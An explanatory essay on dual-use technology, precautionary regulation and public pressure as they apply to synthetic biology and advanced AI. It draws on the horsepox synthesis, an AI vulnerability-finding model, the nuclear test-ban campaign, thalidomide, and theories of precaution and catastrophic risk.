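# Can public pressure and precautionary regulation keep pace with synthetic biology and advanced AI?

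## Dual-use technology, precaution and the lag of law

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of genes, and sometimes whole organisms, from written genetic sequences. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually means the most capable general-purpose models. Companies train these models on enormous amounts of text and code, and the models can now write software and carry out long technical tasks with little supervision. Researchers use both technologies to look for new medicines, but both could also help someone start an epidemic or break the computer systems that hospitals and power grids depend on. Governments have controlled dangerous technologies before, often only after they had spread and caused damage. The question is whether public pressure and early rules can produce controls in time, because both fields change faster than most legislatures work. Much of the vocabulary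 in this debate comes from older disputes about pollution, nuclear power and genetic engineering.

### Dual use

A dual-use technology has beneficial capabilities that can also be used to cause serious harm. Because the same capability produces both the benefit and the harm, a regulator cannot simply order the maker to remove the dangerous part. Regulators must control something else, such as who may have the technology or what they must show before they get it.

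Synthetic DNA is the standard example of dual-use technology in biology. A laboratory sends a commercial supplier a sequence as text and gets the molecules back. In January 2018 a group at the University of Alberta published the complete synthesis of horsepox virus, a relative of the smallpox virus, based on the genetic sequence of a strain found in a Mongolian horse in 1976. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company, paid for the work as a possible step towards a new smallpox vaccine, according to an editorial by Imperiale (2018), *Re-creation of Horsepox Virus*. Noyce and Evans (2018), who did the experiments, accepted in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that any method that can assemble horsepox could also construct smallpox virus. The world's known stocks of smallpox virus are kept under guard in Russia and the United States, and Noyce and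 Evans conceded that synthesis undermines this way of securing any pathogen. A vaccine project and a weapon would need different sequences but would use the same supplier's machines and assembly method.

The researchers acknowledged that their work could be misused, so much of the dispute was about how large the benefit would be. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for a horsepox-based vaccine weak and the business case weaker still. Disagreement over benefits is common in dual-use disputes. A small risk of catastrophe may be worth taking for a vaccine that people need, but it is much harder to defend if the vaccine may never reach a patient.

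The AI example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds flaws in software. The AI company Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and said it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Software owners can use such findings to make repairs, but intruders can use them to break in. Anthropic gave access to around 50 companies and organisations through Project Glasswing and kept the model from the general public, according to KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026), a public-radio report. Ning Zhang, a security researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, thought the danger was real but limited. He told WashU (2026), the university's news service, that finding a weak spot is not the same as exploiting it, and that defenders can inspect their own code while attackers usually have to work from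 outside.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the firms that had early access to the model with Chinese and Russian technology firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, because many more flaws were disclosed while the number exploited did not change. The extra disclosures therefore do not seem to have helped attackers. The comparison does not show what would have happened if attackers had held the same model.

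People may not need coding experience to find serious software flaws. In November 2026, a reporter with none used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours (Otto, 2026, *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*). The flaw was in a plugin for WordPress, the website software, and more than 40,000 sites used the plugin. Otto told those responsible. This is only one case, and a plugin is probably an easier target than an operating system, but someone with malicious intent could have followed the same steps and kept the flaw secret.

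### Two forms of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting when serious harm is possible but unproven. It has a weak and a strong form, and people who argue about "precaution" without saying which they mean tend to misunderstand each other.

The usual source for the weak form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for putting off "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation, though they need only act "according to their capabilities". The principle rules out one reason for delay but does not otherwise specify what a government should do. It also covers only the environment, so applying it to pathogens or software means extending it by analogy.

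The strong form of the precautionary principle dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. Their statement, reprinted by the convening organisation, SEHN, in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment". It drops the words "serious" and "cost-effective". It also places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent rather than the public, and requires decision-makers to examine the full range of alternatives, including no action. The participants thought that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims with the hard job of proving what caused their injuries, and they wanted to reverse this.

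Suppose a company wants to sell a desktop machine that makes any DNA sequence its owner types in. Nobody has yet misused such a machine, and experts disagree about whether an amateur could.

Under the Rio wording, the government cannot wait for the first case. An epidemic would count as serious, so (by the analogy above) officials should look for measures that are worth their cost. They might let sales go ahead but require the machine to reject sequences from dangerous pathogens, or require the company to keep a record of buyers. Officials still have to make the case that the threat is credible and the measure sensible, and Principle 15 would not require a ruinously expensive safeguard, even if it were the only one available.

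Under the Wingspread wording, the company has to make its case first, which most naturally means that it cannot ship the machine until it has done so. A review would also have to consider whether anyone needs a desktop machine when laboratories can already order DNA from suppliers.

The Wingspread statement sets no standard for what the company would have to prove. In its own summary, SEHN says that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness". That is close to impossible for a dual-use product, because the harm depends on the buyer and no testing can establish how every future owner will behave. Read literally, the requirement would let through almost nothing in synthetic biology or AI. A milder reading, on which the company must show that its safeguards withstand a defined set of attempts to defeat them, would let many products through. Defenders of precaution usually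 mean something like this milder reading, though critics usually attack the literal one.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Either form of precaution needs institutions that can act early, and there are two well-known reasons to doubt that they can.

The first is the pacing problem, the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law governing it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in a chapter of Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). He collected examples of technologies that had improved exponentially or nearly so: computing power, DNA synthesis and sequencing, and the resolution of brain scans. He argued that lawmakers write statutes on a "static rather than a dynamic view" of technology, and that legislatures, regulatory agencies and courts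 had all become slower in recent decades. As a result, some problems fall under outdated rules and others under none. Marchant later said in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* that a statute meant to last 20 years could be obsolete in six months. He favoured more adaptable kinds of rule.

Exponential progress in a technology does not necessarily make the laws governing it obsolete. A law against poisoning people, for example, does not go out of date when chemistry advances. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that many new technologies do damage through familiar flows of material and energy, which regulators already know how to measure and limit. Rules go out of date quickly when drafters tie them to a changing technical detail, such as a list of named organisms or a threshold of computing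 power. How far law lags therefore depends a good deal on how legislators draft it, as well as on how fast engineers work.

The second reason is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid harm from a technology, a society has to know about the harm and be able to change the technology. Collingridge argued that these two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, when change is easy, too little is known to justify it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). By then, firms have invested in the technology, other technologies depend on it, and a constituency wants it to continue.

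The pacing problem and the dilemma need different solutions, though people often confuse them. A parliament that could pass a statute overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face the dilemma because it would not know what the statute should say.

The dilemma does not always hold. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation in rich democracies and finds that control repeatedly lagged and then caught up. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started to clean them up, for example. Advocates of control often lost at first and won later, as the damage grew and the remedies got cheaper. But according to the article, catching up late counts as success only if no sudden collapse or irreversible change happens in the meantime. Smog met that condition reasonably well, but a pandemic from an engineered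 virus would not. The article also finds risks harder to manage when they depend on how people respond to an innovation, or when they come from diffuse and loosely defined capabilities. Both descriptions fit general-purpose AI fairly well.

Collingridge wanted societies to prefer technologies they could correct, which meant keeping several options open, favouring many small units over a few huge ones, and not depending on any single design. Writers often cite his dilemma as an argument for strict early control instead, and Genus and Stirling complain that people cite him far more than they engage with him. His advice is good for power stations but fits synthetic biology and advanced AI less well, since nobody can recall an escaped virus or an AI model that strangers have already copied onto their own computers.

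### Hard law and soft law

Hard law is binding, and the state enforces it. ASU News' *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law* (2021) lists legislation, regulations, executive orders, court decisions and local ordinances as hard law. Soft law consists of standards, codes and pledges that set expectations no government can directly enforce. Examples include the genetic engineering guidelines that scientists agreed at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and Anthropic's own decision to restrict Mythos Preview. The United Nations' Rio Declaration, which contains the best-known statement of the precautionary principle, is also soft law because it does not bind governments.

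The line between soft law and binding law is not sharp. *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) notes that research funders can make following a voluntary code a condition of a grant, that insurers can make it a condition of cover, and that governments can sometimes act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A scientist who would lose a grant by ignoring a code has a strong reason to follow it, even if it isn't legally binding.

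He acknowledges the main weakness, which is that the "good guys" comply and the "bad guys" do not. How much this matters depends on the hazard. A pledge to cut emissions still achieves most of its benefit if nine factories out of ten honour it, but when the same share of DNA suppliers honour a pledge to check their orders, a customer with bad intentions can go to the tenth.

### Three tests of keeping pace

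"Keeping pace" can mean at least three things, and a system of rules can do well on one and badly on the others.

One test of keeping pace is whether a binding rule exists before the first grave harm. "Grave" can mean serious or irreversible, the threshold in the Rio Declaration, so that a near miss or a minor accident does not count as failure. The test matters most where a rule made after the harm would not be good enough. No voluntary scheme can pass it, though the early results from Project Glasswing show that an unenforceable arrangement can still do some good.

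A rule also has to cover those who could cause the harm, and with dual-use technology they are often not the easiest to regulate. A statute that bound only the developers of the most powerful AI models would miss anyone working with free ones. National law is also harder to apply when a supplier or developer is in another country.

Another test is updating, meaning whether lawmakers and regulators revise the rule as fast as the technology changes. The number of amendments is a poor measure of this, because a broadly worded rule may need none for decades, while a narrow one may fail within months of a new technique. Rules that fall behind the technology also tend to develop gaps in coverage. Guarding the two known stocks of smallpox virus was a sensible control while they were the only likely source, but it covers less now that a laboratory could in principle recreate the virus from its genetic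 sequence.

A law can pass all three tests, by being early, broad and current, and still fail in practice, or impose burdens that outweigh its benefits.

American law on ozone pollution, one of Marchant's examples in the 2011 book, did well on the coverage test but failed the updating test. Congress set binding requirements for places that had to bring their air up to the federal ozone standard. As federal law, the requirements applied across the country. Congress tied them to the standard then in force and made no allowance for a new one, even though the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to upgrade the standard periodically. Once the agency did so, enforcing the old requirements unaltered would have been absurd.

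## The case that checks are built only under pressure

On one long-standing view, legislatures rarely update old laws until somebody makes it risky for their members not to. The argument is that the gains from a new technology go to a few well-organised companies and agencies, while the risks are spread thinly across millions of people who have never met. A firm that restrains itself alone loses out to its competitors. Politicians and firms therefore leave things as they are until a movement, an election or a disaster changes what they stand to lose.

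### Why large groups stay quiet

The American economist Mancur Olson supplied the first part of this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which asked why large groups so often fail to act on interests that all their members share. A hypothetical safety rule might be worth $10 to each of 50 million people and cost five companies $40 million each, bringing $500 million in benefits for $200 million. A citizen who considers only her own interests will campaign for the rule only if her $10 benefit, multiplied by the increase she can make in the probability that it passes, is worth more to her than the time and effort. Since that increase is close to zero, even writing a letter isn't worthwhile, and she will benefit anyway if other people get the rule passed. Each company has $40 million at stake and a real chance of swaying the result, so it hires lobbyists.

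Olson allowed for exceptions. Small groups can organise because each member gets a large share of the benefit, and big groups can do it if they offer members something that outsiders don't get. But his theory still predicts fewer protest movements than there have been. People march even though no single marcher changes the outcome, presumably because anger, duty or company is reason enough. The theory is better at explaining why people with a scattered interest stay quiet for years than why they suddenly start to protest.

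Dual-use technology makes the imbalance worse, because a company developing a vaccine or an AI model knows what a new rule would cost it, while the future victims of an engineered epidemic do not know that they will be victims.

Firms do sometimes restrain themselves despite competition. No law required Anthropic to keep Mythos Preview from the general public. But the argument depends on such restraint not lasting once a rival offers the same thing. A binding rule helps because the rival has to bear the cost too. When Congress tightened American drug law in 1962, TIME's *Medicine* (1962) predicted that the leading companies would notice little difference, since their standards were already high, while weaker competitors would have to spend money to catch up.

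### Countervailing power and popular movements

MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make a version of this case in *Power and Progress* (2023), a history of who has gained from new technology over a thousand years. They argue that the owners of a technology share its gains when other organised groups are strong enough to make them. They see a parallel between the wealth of today's technology firms and the medieval economy, in which much of the surplus went into cathedrals while living standards stagnated. They propose to change the narrative about technology, build "countervailing powers" and develop specific technical and regulatory remedies (quoted in The Irish Times, 2023). Countervailing powers are organisations, such as trade unions, that can bargain with a technology's owners or block them.

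In *Power, progress, and technology with Daron Acemoglu*, a Pitchfork Economics podcast interview, Acemoglu said there is "no guarantee" of anything like shared prosperity if technology stays in the hands of powerful companies and elites without opposition. This is a weaker claim than saying that prosperity never spreads without opposition.

Reviewers doubted both the book's history and the prospects for its remedies. Noahpinion, in *Book review*, objected to some "very odd examples", among them the German chemist Fritz Haber, whose work the book lists among inventions that brought nothing like shared prosperity. Haber's chemistry was used for poison gas, but it also produced the fertiliser that much of the world's food now depends on. Loungani, in *Live Long and Prosper*, thought the book's own evidence showed that worker organisation mattered more than any other remedy, but pointed out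 that many recent unionisation drives had failed. Safety is probably harder to organise around than pay, because a small change in the chance of a pandemic goes unnoticed, unlike a cut in monthly pay.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, applies the idea to AI and synthetic biology in *The Coming Wave* (2023). He sets out ten steps towards "containment", by which he means the ability to control a technology and, if necessary, stop it. The steps begin with technical safety work by a small number of specialists and widen to include popular movements. Regulation is one of them, but according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, he thinks it cannot contain a technology alone because regulators move too slowly. For Suleyman, then, public pressure supports the other controls but does not replace them.

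### Policy windows and focusing events

Olson's theory explains stalemate. To explain how stalemates end, political scientists usually turn to John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon argued that officials' attention to problems, specialists' work on proposals, and the political mood develop largely independently. A law becomes likely when someone brings the three together during a "policy window", a short period in which action is possible. He called such people policy entrepreneurs, and they may have spent years looking for a problem to attach their proposal to.

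Disasters open some of these windows. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studied "focusing events", which are sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or suggest that worse harm is possible. The public and officials learn of them at about the same time, so officials and industry have no head start in describing the problem. Birkland found that such events have more effect when an organised group is ready to use them.

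*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes the claim that regulation follows tragedy as commonplace among scholars. Its examples of critical events include Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, and the slow accumulation of birth defects from the sedative thalidomide. This category is so broad that a historian could find a tragedy before almost any statute. The claim is interesting only if one can trace how pressure changed particular people's decisions.

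### The campaign against atmospheric nuclear tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear weapons in the open air during the 1950s, and winds carried radioactive fallout around the world. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them later died. Protest grew over the next few years. Americans founded the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in 1957, and the chemist Linus Pauling gathered thousands of scientists' signatures against testing.

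The campaign changed how the American government weighed nuclear testing. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned President Eisenhower that "the slight military gains" from more tests would not make up for the political losses, according to Peace and Health Blog's *From the partial test ban treaty to a nuclear weapons free world* (2023). Eisenhower was open to arms control but had not set out to stop testing. In 1958 the three governments halted their tests and began to negotiate. No treaty bound them, however, and National Security Archive (2003) describes pressure for testing on both sides of the Cold War, which ended the moratorium in 1961. Much like competing firms, neither side wanted to hold back while the other improved its weapons.

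By then scientists and citizens in St. Louis had found a way to show families that children were absorbing fallout. Their Baby Tooth Survey began in December 1958. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, behaves chemically like calcium. It fell on pasture, passed through cows into milk and settled in children's growing teeth, so the amount in a tooth showed how much the child had absorbed while that tooth was forming. Parents sent in their children's shed teeth, and a laboratory at Washington University measured the strontium. The first results, published in the journal *Science* in November 1961, showed levels rising steadily in children born during the 1950s, according to WordDisk's *Baby Tooth Survey*.

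The survey avoided much of Olson's problem because taking part required almost nothing of a family, and because it led parents to think about a risk spread across the whole population in terms of their own child.

Popular accounts tend to exaggerate the tooth survey's effect on the treaty. WordDisk reports that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950, and that the findings helped persuade President Kennedy to sign. But children born in 1963 would not start losing their teeth until about 1969, years after he signed. Missouri Encyclopedia gives a figure that was available in time, a thirty-fold increase since 1951 that the survey announced in 1963. It also suggests that the survey probably contributed to Eisenhower's halt in testing, which is hard to believe because the survey only started in December 1958.

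There is better evidence that the results reached people who influenced policy. The organisers sent information to Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, according to PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*. The physician Eric Reiss presented the findings to the Senate in support of the treaty, according to *Incisors in the heartland* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

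Women Strike for Peace, another protest group, began its campaign in November 1961. A year later, just after the Cuban missile crisis, Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and a founder of SANE, met Kennedy at the White House. According to History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored*, Cousins then went back and forth between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and helped write the June 1963 speech in which Kennedy announced new talks. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August 1963, and the Senate approved it on 24 September.

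Wiesner later credited Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling with persuading Kennedy, rather than "the arms controllers inside government", according to Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*. His account is good evidence because he was there, although he was recalling events afterwards. An essay in The New York Review of Books expresses doubt that public opinion alone would have been enough, citing the shock of the missile crisis and Khrushchev's need to escape the cost of the arms race. Wittner also writes in *Looking Back*, a history of Cousins's part in the affair, that the crisis gave the effort new impetus. Most likely, protest put a test ban on the agenda and kept it there, and the crisis gave both leaders a reason to complete it.

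Public concern also helps to explain what the treaty covered. In August 1962, Kennedy was still insisting on inspections inside the Soviet Union to check for underground tests (Kennedy 1962, *The President's News Conference*). The Soviets would not accept inspections, and the treaty avoided the dispute by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Kennedy told the Senate that it prohibited only tests that the United States could police by itself. The ban dealt with the fallout, and strontium-90 in baby teeth halved in about four years, according to PeaceVoice. The weapons programmes continued with underground tests, and *From Activism to Apathy* describes how public involvement with nuclear weapons then fell to a low level.

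### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

American drug law changed in the same period, but it took a disaster to change it after a long investigation had failed. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly because he thought prices were too high. The resulting bill, described in Greene and Podolsky's *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals* (2012), would have required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug worked, whereas the existing law required only proof of safety. It would also have made companies license important new drugs to competitors after three years, and denied patents to modified drugs that were not significantly better than the originals.

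The industry and the American Medical Association fought the bill. In June 1962 officials from the Kennedy administration joined the industry in offering a substitute with no patent provisions. Kefauver protested, the administration's support weakened, and the bill looked dead to observers.

Meanwhile the Merrell company had been trying to sell thalidomide in the United States. A West German firm had introduced the drug in the 1950s, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to patients, including pregnant women with morning sickness. Merrell applied to the FDA in September 1960, and the law then allowed it to start selling the drug if the agency did not act within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had just joined the agency, sent the application back as incomplete. She then read in a British medical journal that the drug could damage nerves, and asked for evidence that it was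 safe in pregnancy. Merrell complained to her superior, who backed her, as the FDA historian John Swann explains in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*.

In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz publicly connected thalidomide with a wave of babies born with missing or stunted limbs. About 10,000 were born worldwide. Helen Taussig, an American cardiologist who had seen some of the children in Europe, brought the news to the FDA and to Congress in 1962, but the press carried a couple of reports and lost interest. In July Kefauver's staff leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to approve the drug to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the front page.

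The public then learned that Americans had already been taking the drug. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that Merrell had distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients in supposed clinical trials. Doctors linked the drug to deformities in 17 American babies, though in several cases the parents had obtained it abroad.

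Within weeks Kennedy was asking for a tougher law. On 1 August he complained that the bill before the Senate did not go far enough, and two days later he sent the committee amendments (Kennedy 1962, *Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). The outcry made the subject urgent, but his administration had already recommended some reforms in March. Both houses passed the bill unanimously on 2 October, and Kennedy signed it eight days later. TIME attributed its passage to "national shock" rather than to Kefauver's three-year investigation, and to congressional leaders' fear that public anguish would turn into anger.

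The episode fits Kingdon's account closely, including the policy entrepreneur, Kefauver, who already had a bill and needed a problem to attach it to. The law's best-known requirement, proof that a drug works, came from Kefauver's hearings, where a former company executive had testified that some products on the market were useless. It had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Other parts did respond to the disaster. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* says the agency drafted provisions specifically to prevent another thalidomide, and the final law required informed consent from trial subjects.

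The patent provisions never came back, so the industry still kept what it cared about most. Over the following decade, the new law drove about 600 ineffective medicines off the market, according to Greene and Podolsky. But enforcement needed funding every year, including after press coverage had faded. At the height of the scandal, congressional negotiators agreed to increase FDA staff by 25 per cent. Distillations, a history of science magazine, nonetheless describes a repeated failure since the early 1960s to give the agency enough money for its new duties.

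### Does pressure follow the real risks?

Critics reply that public pressure responds more to dread than to actual danger. Paul Slovic, an American psychologist, found in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that people want strict regulation of hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary, while experts' judgements of risk track expected deaths more closely. Critics of the campaign against genetically modified crops say the same of it. Even John F. Kennedy, who wanted nuclear tests to stop, conceded part of this point about fallout. As a senator, he said in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at Wisconsin Association of Student Councils* (1960) that the radiation from tests so far was no serious threat to mankind as a whole.

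Frightened legislators may also write bad rules. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, published in January 2026, calls the 1962 law "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and criticizes its reliance on animal testing. Thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals, so a company could have tested it on pregnant rats and mice and still sold it.

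On fallout, Kennedy told the students that no dose of radiation was too small to do harm, so even a tiny risk, spread over enough children, would mean a few cases of cancer. Nobody had asked those children's permission. The public can reasonably weigh that lack of consent separately from the number of deaths.

The charge of panic is also only partly right about the drug law. Kefauver had worked on it for three years before public fear got it through Congress. When the public is frightened, legislators can pass a sensible proposal that specialists have already prepared. But they may never act on a risk that attracts little attention. The 1938 law let companies sell useless medicines for 24 years, until a scandal about a different problem led Congress to stop them.

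### Is pressure necessary?

Another objection is that experts and officials sometimes build checks without a mass movement behind them. Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide without public pressure to do so. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 restricted their own experiments, and President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without a popular campaign on the scale of the one against nuclear fallout.

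Defenders of the argument can say that Kelsey was using a power that an earlier disaster had created. In 1937 an American company sold an anti-infective drug dissolved in a chemical related to antifreeze. It had not tested the mixture for safety, because no law required it to, and more than 100 people died. Congress had been delaying reform bills despite pressure from journalists and consumer groups, but in 1938 it passed the law that Kelsey later enforced. This is a good reply about Kelsey, but using it too freely makes the argument impossible to refute, because one can nearly always find some scandal in the previous 25 years.

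Asilomar and the renunciation of biological weapons are evidence against the claim that effective checks never appear without public pressure, unless "pressure" is stretched to cover almost anything. But neither case required anyone to defeat an organised industry, since the scientists were limiting their own work and Nixon was giving up weapons under his own command. A narrower claim, that pressure is necessary when a check would seriously harm a powerful group's interests, is consistent with both examples and with the history of Kefauver's bill, though two American successes from the early 1960s are not enough to establish it.

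The weak claim, that pressure makes checks more likely and stricter, has better support. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) analyzed Cold War decisions statistically, with supporting case studies, and found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms control. The weak claim also allows for cases where pressure fails. Thalidomide did far more damage in Britain than in the United States, and British officials were already debating reform, yet Parliament did not pass the Medicines Act until 1968. It came into force only in 1971, as *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* recounts. Even then it applied only to new drugs, and the review of older ones lasted until 1990. Congress probably acted faster partly because it already had a bill waiting when the scandal broke.

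The source of the pressure affects when checks are built. The test-ban campaigners won a binding rule without a catastrophe at home, by publicising a harm that was still small for any one child. The drug law passed only after thalidomide had injured thousands of children, most of them in other countries. The United States had time to learn from those countries because the drug's harm did not spread from person to person. An engineered virus could reach the United States before Congress could respond.

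## The case for acting before harm is proved

People usually discover a technology's dangers through the damage it does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that by the time scientists had established the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe harm. The case for precaution is strongest where a mistake might be impossible to recover from, unlike those made with asbestos or smog.

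The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave this position its moral basis in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that older ethics dealt mostly with people who lived near one another at the same time, whereas modern technology lets one generation change the conditions of life for later ones, who cannot consent or complain. Since nobody can predict such distant effects well, Jonas wanted decision-makers to give the bad forecast more weight than the good one when humanity's existence was at stake. He thought people could gamble with their own money but had no right to gamble with what belongs to everyone else. He allowed leaders to take an enormous risk to escape an even greater evil, but not to improve a life that was already tolerable.

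That exception makes Jonas harder to apply to synthetic biology, because its researchers often say they are trying to escape an evil, namely disease. He also gave little guidance on how to tell a serious warning from a silly one.

### The arithmetic of ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, by Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), tries to give precaution a mathematical basis. It limits the principle to "ruin", meaning a loss that spreads through a whole system and from which the system cannot recover. Even a fatal road accident does not qualify, because one crash does not set off others around the world.

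Suppose an activity carries a probability p of irreversible catastrophe each year. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of a catastrophe at some point is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an activity has a 0.1% chance of causing harm each year, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 years is about 10%. If the annual chance is 1%, the figure is about 63%. A regulator who considered each year separately could reasonably approve the activity 100 times and end up accepting odds that nobody would have agreed to at the start. Risk also accumulates across laboratories. Twenty laboratories that each run a 0.1% annual risk reach a combined risk of about 10% in five years.

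The formula assumes that p stays the same, that surviving one period gives no information about the next, and that the activity never stops. The result can change a great deal if these assumptions do. If safety improvements halved a 1% risk every year, the total risk over all future years would be only about 2%. If there is instead an even chance that the activity is harmless and an even chance that it carries a 1% annual risk, the risk over 100 years is about 32% and never exceeds 50%, however long the activity continues. Taleb and colleagues say that people must treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable, but this follows only if the risk is real and does not shrink fast enough. Nobody has measured p for an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe, so these percentages show how small risks accumulate and are not forecasts.

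Taleb and colleagues then make the more doubtful assumption that ruin, because it is permanent, does infinite harm. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinite harm, gives infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. But if two options both carry a tiny chance of ruin, their expected harms are both infinite and can't be compared. For example, allowing a line of research might cause a pandemic, while banning it might leave the world without a cure for one. The argument doesn't need infinite harm, since a 0.1% chance of killing a billion people amounts to a million expected deaths, which is enough to justify an expensive precaution.

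Taleb and colleagues are more convincing about uncertainty. They argue that doubts about a scientific model, which people often treat as a reason to relax, should make us more careful when harms are "fat-tailed". Pandemics are fat-tailed because a single one can kill more people than all the others put together. If experts are unsure how far an engineered virus would spread, it could turn out milder than they expect or much worse, and the much worse cases account for most of the expected deaths.

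The case for precaution depends heavily on which risks count as systemic. Taleb and colleagues exclude small-scale nuclear power, because they think its accidents stay local, and include genetically modified crops, because these can spread and interbreed with wild plants. But an irreversible change isn't necessarily ruinous. A gene that escapes from a crop into a wild relative may be impossible to remove, though that alone doesn't show that it could destroy the food supply.

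### When to guard against the worst outcome

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who writes on climate change, took a different route in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He started from maximin, a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Followed everywhere, maximin would be absurd, since it would stop people from having routine surgery. Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner argued that the rule is reasonable under these conditions:

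- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic ones.

Gardiner added the last condition to keep out far-fetched disasters.

An engineered epidemic meets most of these conditions. Estimates of its probability are little better than guesses, the outcome would be unacceptable, and the synthesis of horsepox made the threat more realistic. But synthetic biology as a whole and advanced AI both fail the condition about gains, because sick people care a great deal about new medicines. With AI, it is also harder to identify a threat that is both realistic and irreversible. An AI-assisted attack on hospital computers is realistic, but societies could recover from it. Permanent loss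 of control over an AI system would meet the standard of irreversibility, but experts disagree about how realistic it is.

The conditions therefore fit particular projects better than whole fields. If Koblentz was right that the horsepox vaccine had little scientific or commercial value, the horsepox experiment came much closer to meeting them than synthetic biology as a whole does.

Other philosophers have questioned whether Gardiner found the right foundation for precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that his principle matches our intuitions even about the central cases, and looks instead to the varied precautions people use in navigation. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the precautionary principle rests better on avoiding risk than on disliking unknown probabilities. If precaution depended on not knowing the probabilities, the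 case for it would end once someone produced a trustworthy estimate. On the risk-avoidance view, a government that knew the chance of a catastrophe was one in a thousand could still reasonably give that catastrophe extra weight.

### The vulnerable world

In his 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would follow if a future technology made mass destruction easy. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but no one knows whether the urn contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, he set the threshold for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

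"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a paper by Nick Bostrom, describes a thought experiment in which anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists in the 1930s did not know that bombs would need materials that are hard to get. If bombs had been that easy to make, a few malicious people in each country could have destroyed cities, and punishing them afterwards would have achieved little.

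Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly suffer devastation unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can do little to prevent crimes, the world has no effective way of governing itself, and people's motives vary widely. Leaving it would take far stronger preventive policing and global governance. He illustrates the policing with a device that everyone would wear and that would send video and sound to monitors who could call in the police.

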